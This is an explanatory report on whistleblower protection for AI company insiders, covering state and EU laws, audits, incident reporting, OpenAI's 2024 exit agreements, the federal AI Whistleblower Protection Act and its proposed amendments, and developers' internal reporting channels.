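# Whistleblower protection in AI governance, and how it works with audits, incident reports and safety frameworks

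## What whistleblower protection is and what audits, incident reports and safety frameworks do

Whistleblower protection consists of the laws and company rules that shield people who report danger or wrongdoing they come across at work. In the United States, Congress built it up one industry at a time, including railways, food plants and securities firms. California, Illinois and the European Union have since extended it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decide how much of what they find to publish. Governments also seek this evidence by requiring developers to publish safety plans and summaries of tests and to report accidents, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. All of these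 measures depend to some degree on what the developer discloses, whereas an employee may have seen what it withheld. The recitals of the European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), describe insiders' reports as "one upstream component of enforcement" because they give authorities the information they need to start an investigation.

A whistleblower is someone who learns of a danger or wrongdoing through their work and reports it to someone who could act on it, even if they only tell their manager. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its content, who makes it and who receives it. Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for making a report. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under about two dozen federal laws. It gives its staff a list of 21 examples of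 retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, blacklisting and threats to call the immigration authorities. Its general test is whether the act could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting.

Whistleblowers can report through an internal channel, such as a company hotline, a named officer or the board, or through an external one, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. People often try an internal channel first. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) followed 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries from their first report to their last. Half began inside the organisation, but by the final report more than 80% had gone outside it. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases (the range reflects cases where the record is unclear). The sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, all of whom had some success with their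 reports, so the figures describe famous cases. They leave out people whose manager fixed the problem quickly and people who lost their job and gave up.

### The parts of a protection law

A whistleblower protection law must specify whom it covers. American statutes on private companies usually cover only employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group for the state's governor, leaves open whether to cover contractors, since wider coverage means more reporting channels and more cost. The question matters more in AI than in most industries because outsiders do some of the testing. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for covering them in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* because testers and auditors are well placed to notice new risks. The opening chapter of the EU directive, *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, also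 protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation in the whistleblower's place.

Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that safety researchers raise concerns as a routine part of their job. Unless the statute covers such reports, known as duty speech, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported an alarming result was only doing her job and made no protected disclosure.

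California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of a broken law or regulation. LawAI gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a model even though its own staff found that, with a little coaxing, the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If no law forbids the release, the statute does not protect an employee who warns the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes the same gap for a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. Illinois closes the gap for all employees by protecting whistleblowers who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger" to the public. California has narrowed it with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers.

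Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on who receives it. Disclosures to supervisors, regulators and attorneys general are usually protected, but disclosures to the press are a harder case. OSHA's manual counts talking to the media about an unsafe workplace as protected activity, so Ganz and Koch go too far when they call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States and advise against asking for it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and publishes a guide to the new laws, notes that Illinois's SB 315 protects certain disclosures without naming any recipient and so may cover disclosures to the press.

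Whistleblowers can also be sued over the documents they disclose. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued over the test logs she attached. Non-disclosure agreements can also weaken a good statute. LawAI argues that a broad agreement deters people even where a court would refuse to enforce it, because nobody can be sure of that in advance, and it wants the statute to void such terms.

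Most laws protect whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a person of similar expertise would have reached in the same circumstances. OSHA's manual mentions one exception, for truck drivers who refuse to drive because they say the trip would break a safety regulation. These drivers must show that the trip would actually have broken it.

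The usual remedies for retaliation are money or reinstatement. Compensation is complicated in AI because much of an engineer's pay can be equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Existing statutes do not expressly mention equity, although courts have sometimes restored it. Many engineers also hold visas that depend on their employment, and winning after two years is of little use to someone who had to leave the country in the first months. Ganz and Koch want judges to be able to block a dismissal early, on a showing of reasonable cause. A dismissal that stands during the case also has a chilling effect on colleagues, who stay silent about problems because they fear the consequences.

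### The contributing-factor test

Few employers write down that they fired someone for reporting, so the outcome of a case often depends on who has to prove the reason. Under OSHA's manual, investigators check whether the employee made a protected report, the employer knew or suspected it, the employee then suffered an adverse action, and the report helped cause that action. Suspicion is enough, as when OSHA receives a complaint about a plant's only lathe and the manager can work out that it came from the only lathe operator. Members of a five-person team that tests models for one kind of danger would be almost as easy to identify.

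Sixteen of the federal statutes that OSHA enforces use the contributing-factor test for causation. An engineer might report an unsafe release in March, miss two deadlines in April and lose her job in May. Under this test, she has to show that her report probably played some part in the decision, even a small one alongside the missed deadlines. The short time between her report and her dismissal may help her, as may a change in a manager's tone or evidence that colleagues missed deadlines and kept their jobs. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OSHA's manual explains this standard as meaning highly probable or reasonably certain.

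Other laws require different proof. Under the general workplace-safety statute, the engineer would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. European Union law requires her to prove less than either American test does. Once she shows that she reported and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

The US Supreme Court considered the American test in the case of Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS. Murray told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and the bank fired him soon afterwards. According to the court's summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the justices held unanimously that he did not have to prove retaliatory intent, meaning something like hostility. An employer can therefore lose even if it removed a whistleblower without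 such intent, for example to avoid conflict.

Courts have not settled how small a part a whistleblower's report can play in a dismissal and still count as a "contributing factor". The trial judge in *Murray v. UBS* told the jury that anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision would count. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) argues that the report must have had "a share in bringing about" the dismissal, and that a tendency to affect it is not enough. On 24 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the question, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. SB 53 (text on FindLaw) uses "contributing factor" without defining it, so the same dispute may arise in AI cases.

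### What developers, evaluators and auditors disclose

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish one and allow fines if they do not follow it, although the Illinois requirement does not start until 2028. A model report accompanies each new model. METR explains that, under the state laws, this report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send a fuller report to the European regulator, the AI Office, and have to publish a summary only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

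Outside evaluation and auditing overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any work that measures or characterises a model or the organisation around it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. It defines an audit as doing both, against stated standards and with deep access to non-public information. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and companies had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of any deeper work.

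Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At the lowest level, the auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. They roughly estimate that such an audit takes some weeks and costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level takes months and costs perhaps a million dollars or more. Its auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read decision records and interview staff, so they can catch a company that has published only its favourable results. They still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest. Only the two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. The Illinois audit is of a different type, which METR describes as a procedural check of whether the developer followed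 its framework and published the required reports, not of whether the model is safe.

An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, California gives 15 days, and all three shorten the limit to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code sets limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares incident reporting to the systems that collect reports of medical complications and equipment failures, where many small reports together can reveal a hazard that no single report shows.

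When a developer leaves something out, each of these mechanisms fails at a different point.

| Mechanism | Who produces the information | Who can check it | What it misses when the developer leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Anyone can read the promises; only people with inside access can see whether staff keep them | Dangers the developer chose not to list, and departures from the plan |
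| Published model report | The developer | Readers can compare it with the framework; a regulator can ask for more where the law allows | Tests and results that do not appear in it |
| Outside evaluation | An outside evaluator, with access the developer grants | The evaluator, by running its own tests | Models, versions and settings the evaluator never received |
| Audit | An auditor, from company records, interviews and tests | The auditor; in Illinois, state officials can ask for the unredacted report | At the lowest level, any intentional concealment; at the next, whatever lies outside the sample |
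| Incident report | The developer, sometimes also its customers and users | The authority that receives it, if it can investigate | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident, and incidents nobody reports |
| Insider report | An employee or contractor with direct knowledge | A recipient with the expertise and the legal power to obtain records | Whatever no insider saw, understood or dared to report |

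### A missing test result

A hypothetical developer runs eleven tests before it releases a model. In the ninth, with the safeguards switched off, the model gives untrained people real help towards making a biological weapon, an ability that the company's safety framework lists as a reason to delay release. The managers decide that the testers ran the ninth test badly, publish a report on the other ten, and release the model. One of the five testers believes the ninth test was sound.

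The framework supplies the rule that the company may have broken, provided its wording is precise. Omitting a test from the model report would not break a promise to "consider all relevant evidence". The report shows ten tests, and a reader would need a list of planned tests, published or filed with a regulator beforehand by the company, to notice that one is missing.

An outside evaluator could discover the ability independently if it had the version without safeguards, a comparable test and enough time. The EU's code recommends allowing at least twenty business days for this before release. Even then, the evaluator would not learn that the company already knew about the danger.

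An auditor at the lowest level would probably accept the list of ten. An auditor who spent several months going through the test logs could find the eleventh, but only if the company had kept that log and the sample included it. The Illinois auditor could then report that the published summary was incomplete, but would also need the logs to do so. Incident reporting would not help at this stage because no one has misused the model yet.

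The tester already has the information but lacks a safe way to pass it on. Where the law requires the model report to include test results, the omission may itself be a violation, and she can report it without showing that the model is dangerous. Elsewhere, she would need a statute that protects warnings about danger whether or not a law was broken. A reasonable belief is enough in both cases, so she stays protected even if the managers turn out to be right about the ninth test. Anonymity would do little for someone on a team of five, so she depends on the rule against retaliation. She also needs a recipient who can act on her report.

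### What an insider's report needs

Suppose an employee tells a state official that her company left out a test. If the company has a safety framework or a reporting duty, the official can check its conduct against a written commitment. Otherwise, the official has learned only that scientists disagree about how to run an experiment. Some developers connect their frameworks to whistleblowing themselves. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets staff use the company's reporting channels, anonymously if they wish, to raise concerns about the framework and how the company carries it out.

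The official also has to be able to find out whether the tester is right. Ganz and Koch ask that any agency that receives AI reports have access to technical experts, and they consider an agency with the power to act at least as important as the protection itself. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, explains that California relies heavily on tips because its law provides no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. A tip can start an inquiry there, but somebody must still obtain the logs and understand them.

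Audits help with this, and insiders help auditors. Brundage and colleagues list protected channels for employees and random sampling of logs among the safeguards they want against selective disclosure. An auditor who hears about the ninth test knows which log to ask for. The audit also protects the developer, since an expert who repeats the test may find that the managers had good reason to discard it.

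Recipients can also discourage reporting by never answering. Beri and Baker studied people who did eventually report, and found that doubt that anyone would act, like fear of retaliation, was present in a large share of cases. The EU's directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Where people have no protection and don't expect an answer, an outsider can infer very little from an absence of complaints.

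Five questions apply to any case in which an insider might have spoken:

1. Who knew? The answer may be a whole department or two people, and it decides how easily an employer could guess the source.
2. Whom could they tell? A channel counts only if it was open to that person, for that subject, at that time.
3. What could the recipient verify? This depends on expertise, on the power to demand records, and on a written commitment or rule to compare them with.
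4. What protected them? The statute matters, and so do the contracts they had signed, the burden of proof, and how soon a court could step in.
5. What changed? A company may have corrected a report, delayed a release, rewritten a policy, or dismissed the person who raised the matter and carried on.

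## OpenAI's exit agreements and the federal bill that followed

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the promise had no end date and covered criticism based on facts already public. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned.

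Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, risked losing nearly $2 million when he refused to sign the exit agreement so that he could warn the public about the technology (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). After the press took up the story, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the clauses and said it would leave them out of future exit agreements.

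No court or regulator had ruled on the clauses by then. LawAI points out that the law still allows what OpenAI proposed, so another developer could write similar clauses. Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports would probably not have revealed them. Frameworks and model reports cover what a model can do, and an auditor who interviews current staff does not meet the people who have signed and left.

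Lawyers for a group of current and former employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They argued that OpenAI's agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17 because they made no exception for people who report securities violations to the commission. The rule forbids companies to impede such reports, whether or not they actually stop anyone from reporting. The SEC's response to the complaint is not publicly known. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill of that name, notes that the SEC has repeatedly used the rule against restrictive contracts, but mentions no action against OpenAI. Even a ruling against the company would have done little for someone worried about a dangerous model, since the rule protects communication with a securities regulator.

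### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
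2. It will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff take these concerns to the same recipients or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

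The signatories asked companies for promises and explained why they thought the law fell short. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," they wrote, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

California law already gave OpenAI's employees some protection. Section 1102.5 of the state Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An employee who thought that OpenAI had defrauded its investors about safety tests could therefore have reported it in 2024 with the law's protection, even though no securities statute mentioned AI. The section also forbids company policies that prevent such reports, so OpenAI's agreements were legally doubtful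 wherever they stopped people from reporting a crime to the authorities.

The signatories were right that some dangers break no law, and an employee may not even know whether a law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks, with safeguards its staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes its test results. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but an employee has to decide beforehand whether to speak, when nobody can tell her whether the release is illegal. Bullock and Arnold compare this uncertainty with early online file sharing, where courts took until 2005 to settle which services were lawful.

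Some states protect more kinds of reports than California's general statute does. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state whose law covers reports of danger as well as violations of law, but Illinois now covers both. Judges in many states also let employees sue over a dismissal that offends "public policy", which often includes being fired for a report that protects the public. LawAI warns that even lawyers find it hard to predict how a court will apply that doctrine, which makes it a poor basis for risking a career.

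Section 1102.5 would not have helped Kokotajlo. It protects reports to officials and within the company, but he wanted to speak to the public. He also stood to lose his equity for refusing to sign a contract, not for reporting anything.

The gap the signatories described has narrowed since 2024. Because section 1102.5 covers violations of any law, each new legal duty on AI developers expands what their California employees can safely report. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that breaks its own published safety framework may now be breaking the law. The section still doesn't cover dangers that no law addresses.

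### What the federal bill would protect

In 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's exit agreements. On 15 May 2025, he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. The office of Senator Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, said the bill was a response to the chilling effect of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements.

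The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two kinds of reports. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. A system counts as emerging if it is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. An engineer who reports that outsiders could copy the company's newest model is therefore covered, but may not be if the model is three years old. The term also excludes what people usually call a chatbot vulnerability, such as a trick that makes it give out dangerous instructions, because the trick doesn't let anyone acquire the model.

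Reports about such a trick would have to qualify as reports of an "AI violation", the bill's other category. This covers any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, and any failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger clause is the main way the bill addresses the concerns of the Right to Warn letter's signatories, since it applies even when the company's conduct is legal.

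The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the law protecting federal whistleblowers, and courts have interpreted them for about three decades. Sayidali and colleagues stress that judges have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. SB 53 sets a higher threshold for many disclosures, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold still expect that the federal bill would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A tester who has watched a particular model help untrained people towards a biological weapon has something specific to report. A researcher's belief that the whole industry is heading towards systems nobody can control is probably not specific enough, although fears of that kind helped prompt the 2024 letter.

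The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost anyone in commerce who pays them for work, so it would cover a hospital that uses AI to sort patients as well as a frontier developer. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. The scope of that exclusion is unclear because the bill's definition of AI also includes machine-learning techniques in general.

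Under the bill, a whistleblower could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report to her supervisor, or to someone else working for the company who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill would also protect people who testify or assist in an official investigation. It does not mention journalists or outside auditors. Leaving out auditors is a serious omission in a bill meant to work alongside audits, because an employee who told an auditor about a missing test might have to argue that the auditor was "working for the employer" and had authority to investigate.

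Employees who hand over documents may also lack protection, because the bill covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. If the tester gives an official her logs to prove a danger that breaks no law, the federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover her. Her employer could then argue that her act was not lawful, and the bill's text does not settle the point.

LawAI had also recommended that any federal law set up a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or an office equipped to handle sensitive technical information. The bill creates neither. The law would protect a tester who wrote to her senator, but no agency would be responsible for acting on her report.

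### The route from complaint to compensation

An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the procedure and the contributing-factor test from an aviation law. The Labor Department would have to notify everyone named in the complaint, including the employer.

If the department gave no final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill gives her generous time to sue: six years from the retaliation, or three from when she learned the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues include these limits in their comparison of the bill with best practice. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation law gives employees only 90 days to do so. If that deadline also applies under the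 bill, an employee who waited a year could probably use neither the department nor the court.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. The size of the award would depend heavily on whether lost pay includes equity. Suppose an engineer on Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, roughly half of it equity, wins after a year without work. Her lost salary would be between $240,000 and $312,000. Twice that is about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly her normal pay for a year with equity included, so the doubling would make up for her lost equity and leave little or nothing as a penalty. If a court counted the equity as back pay, she would receive more than $1.1 million.

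Gitau and colleagues think that a court might award equity as back pay or as other damages, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. One California court has held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI has also paid some staff in profit participation units instead of ordinary shares, which complicates the question further. The uncertainty affects senior staff most, since they tend to hold the most equity, and they are also well placed to notice a violation.

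The bill also bars any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving its rights and remedies. An employer could not use a non-disclosure agreement to defeat a claim, or force an employee into private arbitration before she sought relief from the department or the court. Bullock and Arnold consider this a clear answer to the problem that OpenAI's exit papers exposed.

The bill solves only part of that problem. It prevents people from waiving the rights it creates, but those rights cover only reports to officials and within the company. A company could still ask for a lifelong promise not to criticise it in public. It is also unclear whether the bill would have helped Kokotajlo keep his equity, because it forbids retaliation for providing information, and he had refused to sign a document.

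### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. Their proposal on contracts addresses the events of 2024 most directly. Modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, it would forbid employers from imposing or keeping any agreement that people could reasonably understand as a ban on protected reports. The agreement itself would be a violation, so an employee would no longer have to make a report, suffer retaliation and go to court before the law applied to it.

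That change would still leave public criticism unprotected, so a separate amendment deals with disclosures to the public. It would protect them in three situations:

- The employee has reported through other channels and seen no adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

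The protection would not extend to classified information. Together, these two amendments would cover much of what the Right to Warn signatories asked of companies in their first and fourth principles.

Another amendment would extend the bill to outside evaluators. Developers often give evaluation organisations access to unreleased models through unpaid partnerships. The organisation's researchers may then discover that a developer published only the favourable results or misled a regulator about the findings. The bill as written would not protect these researchers from retaliation by the developer, because they do not work for it. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access by a company, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to information about its safety. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include a company that can influence the person's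 work through a contract. Congress has already extended protection to the staff of federal contractors, and the Supreme Court has read a financial whistleblower law to cover contractors' employees.

This amendment would let the evaluation organisation itself bring a claim. That is sensible, because a developer can punish a critical evaluator by refusing to let it test the next model. But the bill's main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, suit such a case badly. An organisation that has lost its access has no job to return to and may have no lost pay to recover, so it would have to ask the court for "any other appropriate remedy". Developers who give access voluntarily might also give less of it if every evaluator could sue them. The amendment would be safer alongside a rule that requires outside testing.

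Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This somewhat overstates her burden, since the bill protects her if she reasonably believes that the response was inadequate. But when a test is disputed, managers have nearly always done something, even if they only met and decided that the test was flawed. Deleting the words would spare her from having to argue about whether that was enough.

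Another amendment would cover breaches of state AI laws. Without it, a researcher who reports that her company has broken California's rules on safety frameworks would have no federal protection unless she could also point to a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a substantial danger. Section 1102.5 would normally protect her, so the amendment matters most to workers in states with weaker laws and to anyone who wants the federal remedies.

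California presumes that a dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill. It would help an employee whose manager left no record of his reasons. It might also give employers their strongest objection, because safety researchers report problems as part of their job. A researcher who sends her supervisor a worrying result every month would always be within the 90 days, so her employer would have to be ready to justify any adverse decision about her.

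The amendments would treat an employer's withdrawal of work visa sponsorship as retaliation if it followed from a worker's report. A worker at risk of losing her status could get permission to stay and work for up to two years without first winning her complaint, and could renew it while the complaint was pending. The amendments would also allow early court orders against a dismissal, which Ganz and Koch recommend too.

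The proposed penalties go well beyond compensation. A company that retaliated could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who knowingly took part could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the victim had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, as many of the people the bill is meant to protect would have done. The drafters expect few prosecutions and intend the penalties mainly as a deterrent, but adding them would give companies that have so far tolerated the bill much more reason to oppose it.

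### Objections and the bill's progress

Bullock and Arnold found no substantial opposition from industry in June 2025. They gave the plausible reason that the bill only forbids companies to retaliate and does not require them to test anything, publish anything or delay a release. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, both usually wary of regulation, had reacted favourably to similar whistleblower proposals in California. Obernolte, a sponsor of the House bill, also led the push for a proposal to override state AI laws.

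The main objection is that whistleblower protection could expose trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods under the pretext of whistleblowing. A public disclosure might also teach criminals or foreign governments how to reproduce a dangerous ability. The bill largely avoids both problems by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. Both would be more serious under the amendment on public disclosure, which excludes classified information but not trade secrets or dangerous technical detail.

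The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, however, the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it at the committee stage, with no committee activity recorded.

The bill's sponsors have also tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Grassley and Coons submitted an amendment to do this on 24 June 2026, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators had not yet voted on it but could take it up later (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to the original bill's, and the amendment as the bill's best chance of a vote. They also mention a broader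 draft, the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower provisions.

In early December 2026 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was not law, and Congress had not yet passed the final defence bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Unless the protections become law as part of another bill before then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where they will need a new committee referral.

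## Reporting channels inside AI companies and the safety frameworks they police

Until Congress passes a federal law, people inside AI companies depend on state law and on whatever reporting channel their employer provides. Having a channel guarantees little protection. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to its *Raising Concerns Policy* web page. A month later, the press reported that the company was pressing departing staff to promise never to criticise it.

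That October, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit for which Gitau and colleagues drafted their amendments. Anthropic has since published a policy that covers only breaches of its safety framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published theirs.

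Outsiders know those three policies mainly from what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains answers from Google DeepMind and xAI, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds Meta's. The table shows these answers alongside the texts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
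|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | For framework breaches only | No, only Google's general code of conduct | No, only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | No |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Staff, and apparently research partners and evaluators | Employees and the extended workforce | Meta personnel | Not stated |
| On what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the framework | Illegality, framework breaches, other safety concerns, misleading claims | Misconduct; a procedure for framework breaches was still in development in mid-2026 | Violations of law |
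| To whom | Manager, Compliance, Legal, HR or hotline | The officer in charge of the framework, another executive, in some cases a board member | Legal, HR, compliance or ethics officers, a board member, an outside party | Internal channels | Manager, Legal or HR |
| Anonymously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards |
| Who investigates | An assigned team for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns | Not named in the framework | A whistleblowing function that needs no management approval | The same, by Meta's account | The same, by xAI's account |
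| Does the board see reports? | Case by case | Every quarter | The board or its audit committee shares oversight | Not stated | Not stated |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, with a list of examples | Forbidden | Forbidden, with no examples |
| Outside disclosure | Any authority, without notice to OpenAI | No contract may stop people raising safety concerns in public | Regulators, and in some cases the press | Information on outside authorities | A competent regulator |

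OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026 version) treats AI safety concerns differently from misconduct reports. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision at issue with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance can accept the decision or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

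A breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern but also treats intentional violations of company policy on safe testing as misconduct. An employee who thinks her managers broke the framework on purpose should therefore say so in her report, because alleging intent could lead to a formal investigation.

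OpenAI's staff may go to any authority without telling the company first, but OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. Only its policy's appendix for the European Union describes situations in which the law may protect going public. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators and journalists, OpenAI chose the answer "full", with a note that mentioned only government agencies. Google DeepMind chose the same answer but also said that its confidentiality clauses limit public disclosure. Employees of either company would be unwise to rely on those answers when deciding whether to talk to a reporter.

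xAI's policy covers only violations of law, so a breach of the company's own safety framework would fall outside it unless the breach were also illegal. In California it now may be. Meta plans to let staff report breaches of its framework anonymously, but all such reports would end up with an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The first of those two executives, at least, probably has a stake in releasing the models.

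### How Anthropic ties its channel to its framework

A reporting channel can help enforce a safety framework if staff can report a breach of the framework without having to prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic has the most developed published procedure of this kind. Version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of carrying it out.

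Staff can report a possible breach, by name or anonymously, to that officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, correcting any breach it confirms, and documenting the report and the findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

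Other parts of the framework give staff information on which to base a report. Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports on its models but shares the final unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed the framework's main procedures, and its findings could confirm or contradict what staff have reported.

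AIWI notes that the procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it leaves out illegal conduct and other misconduct unrelated to the framework. Anthropic handles those under unpublished internal policies. In its 2026 answers to the Future of Life Institute, the company said it had also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

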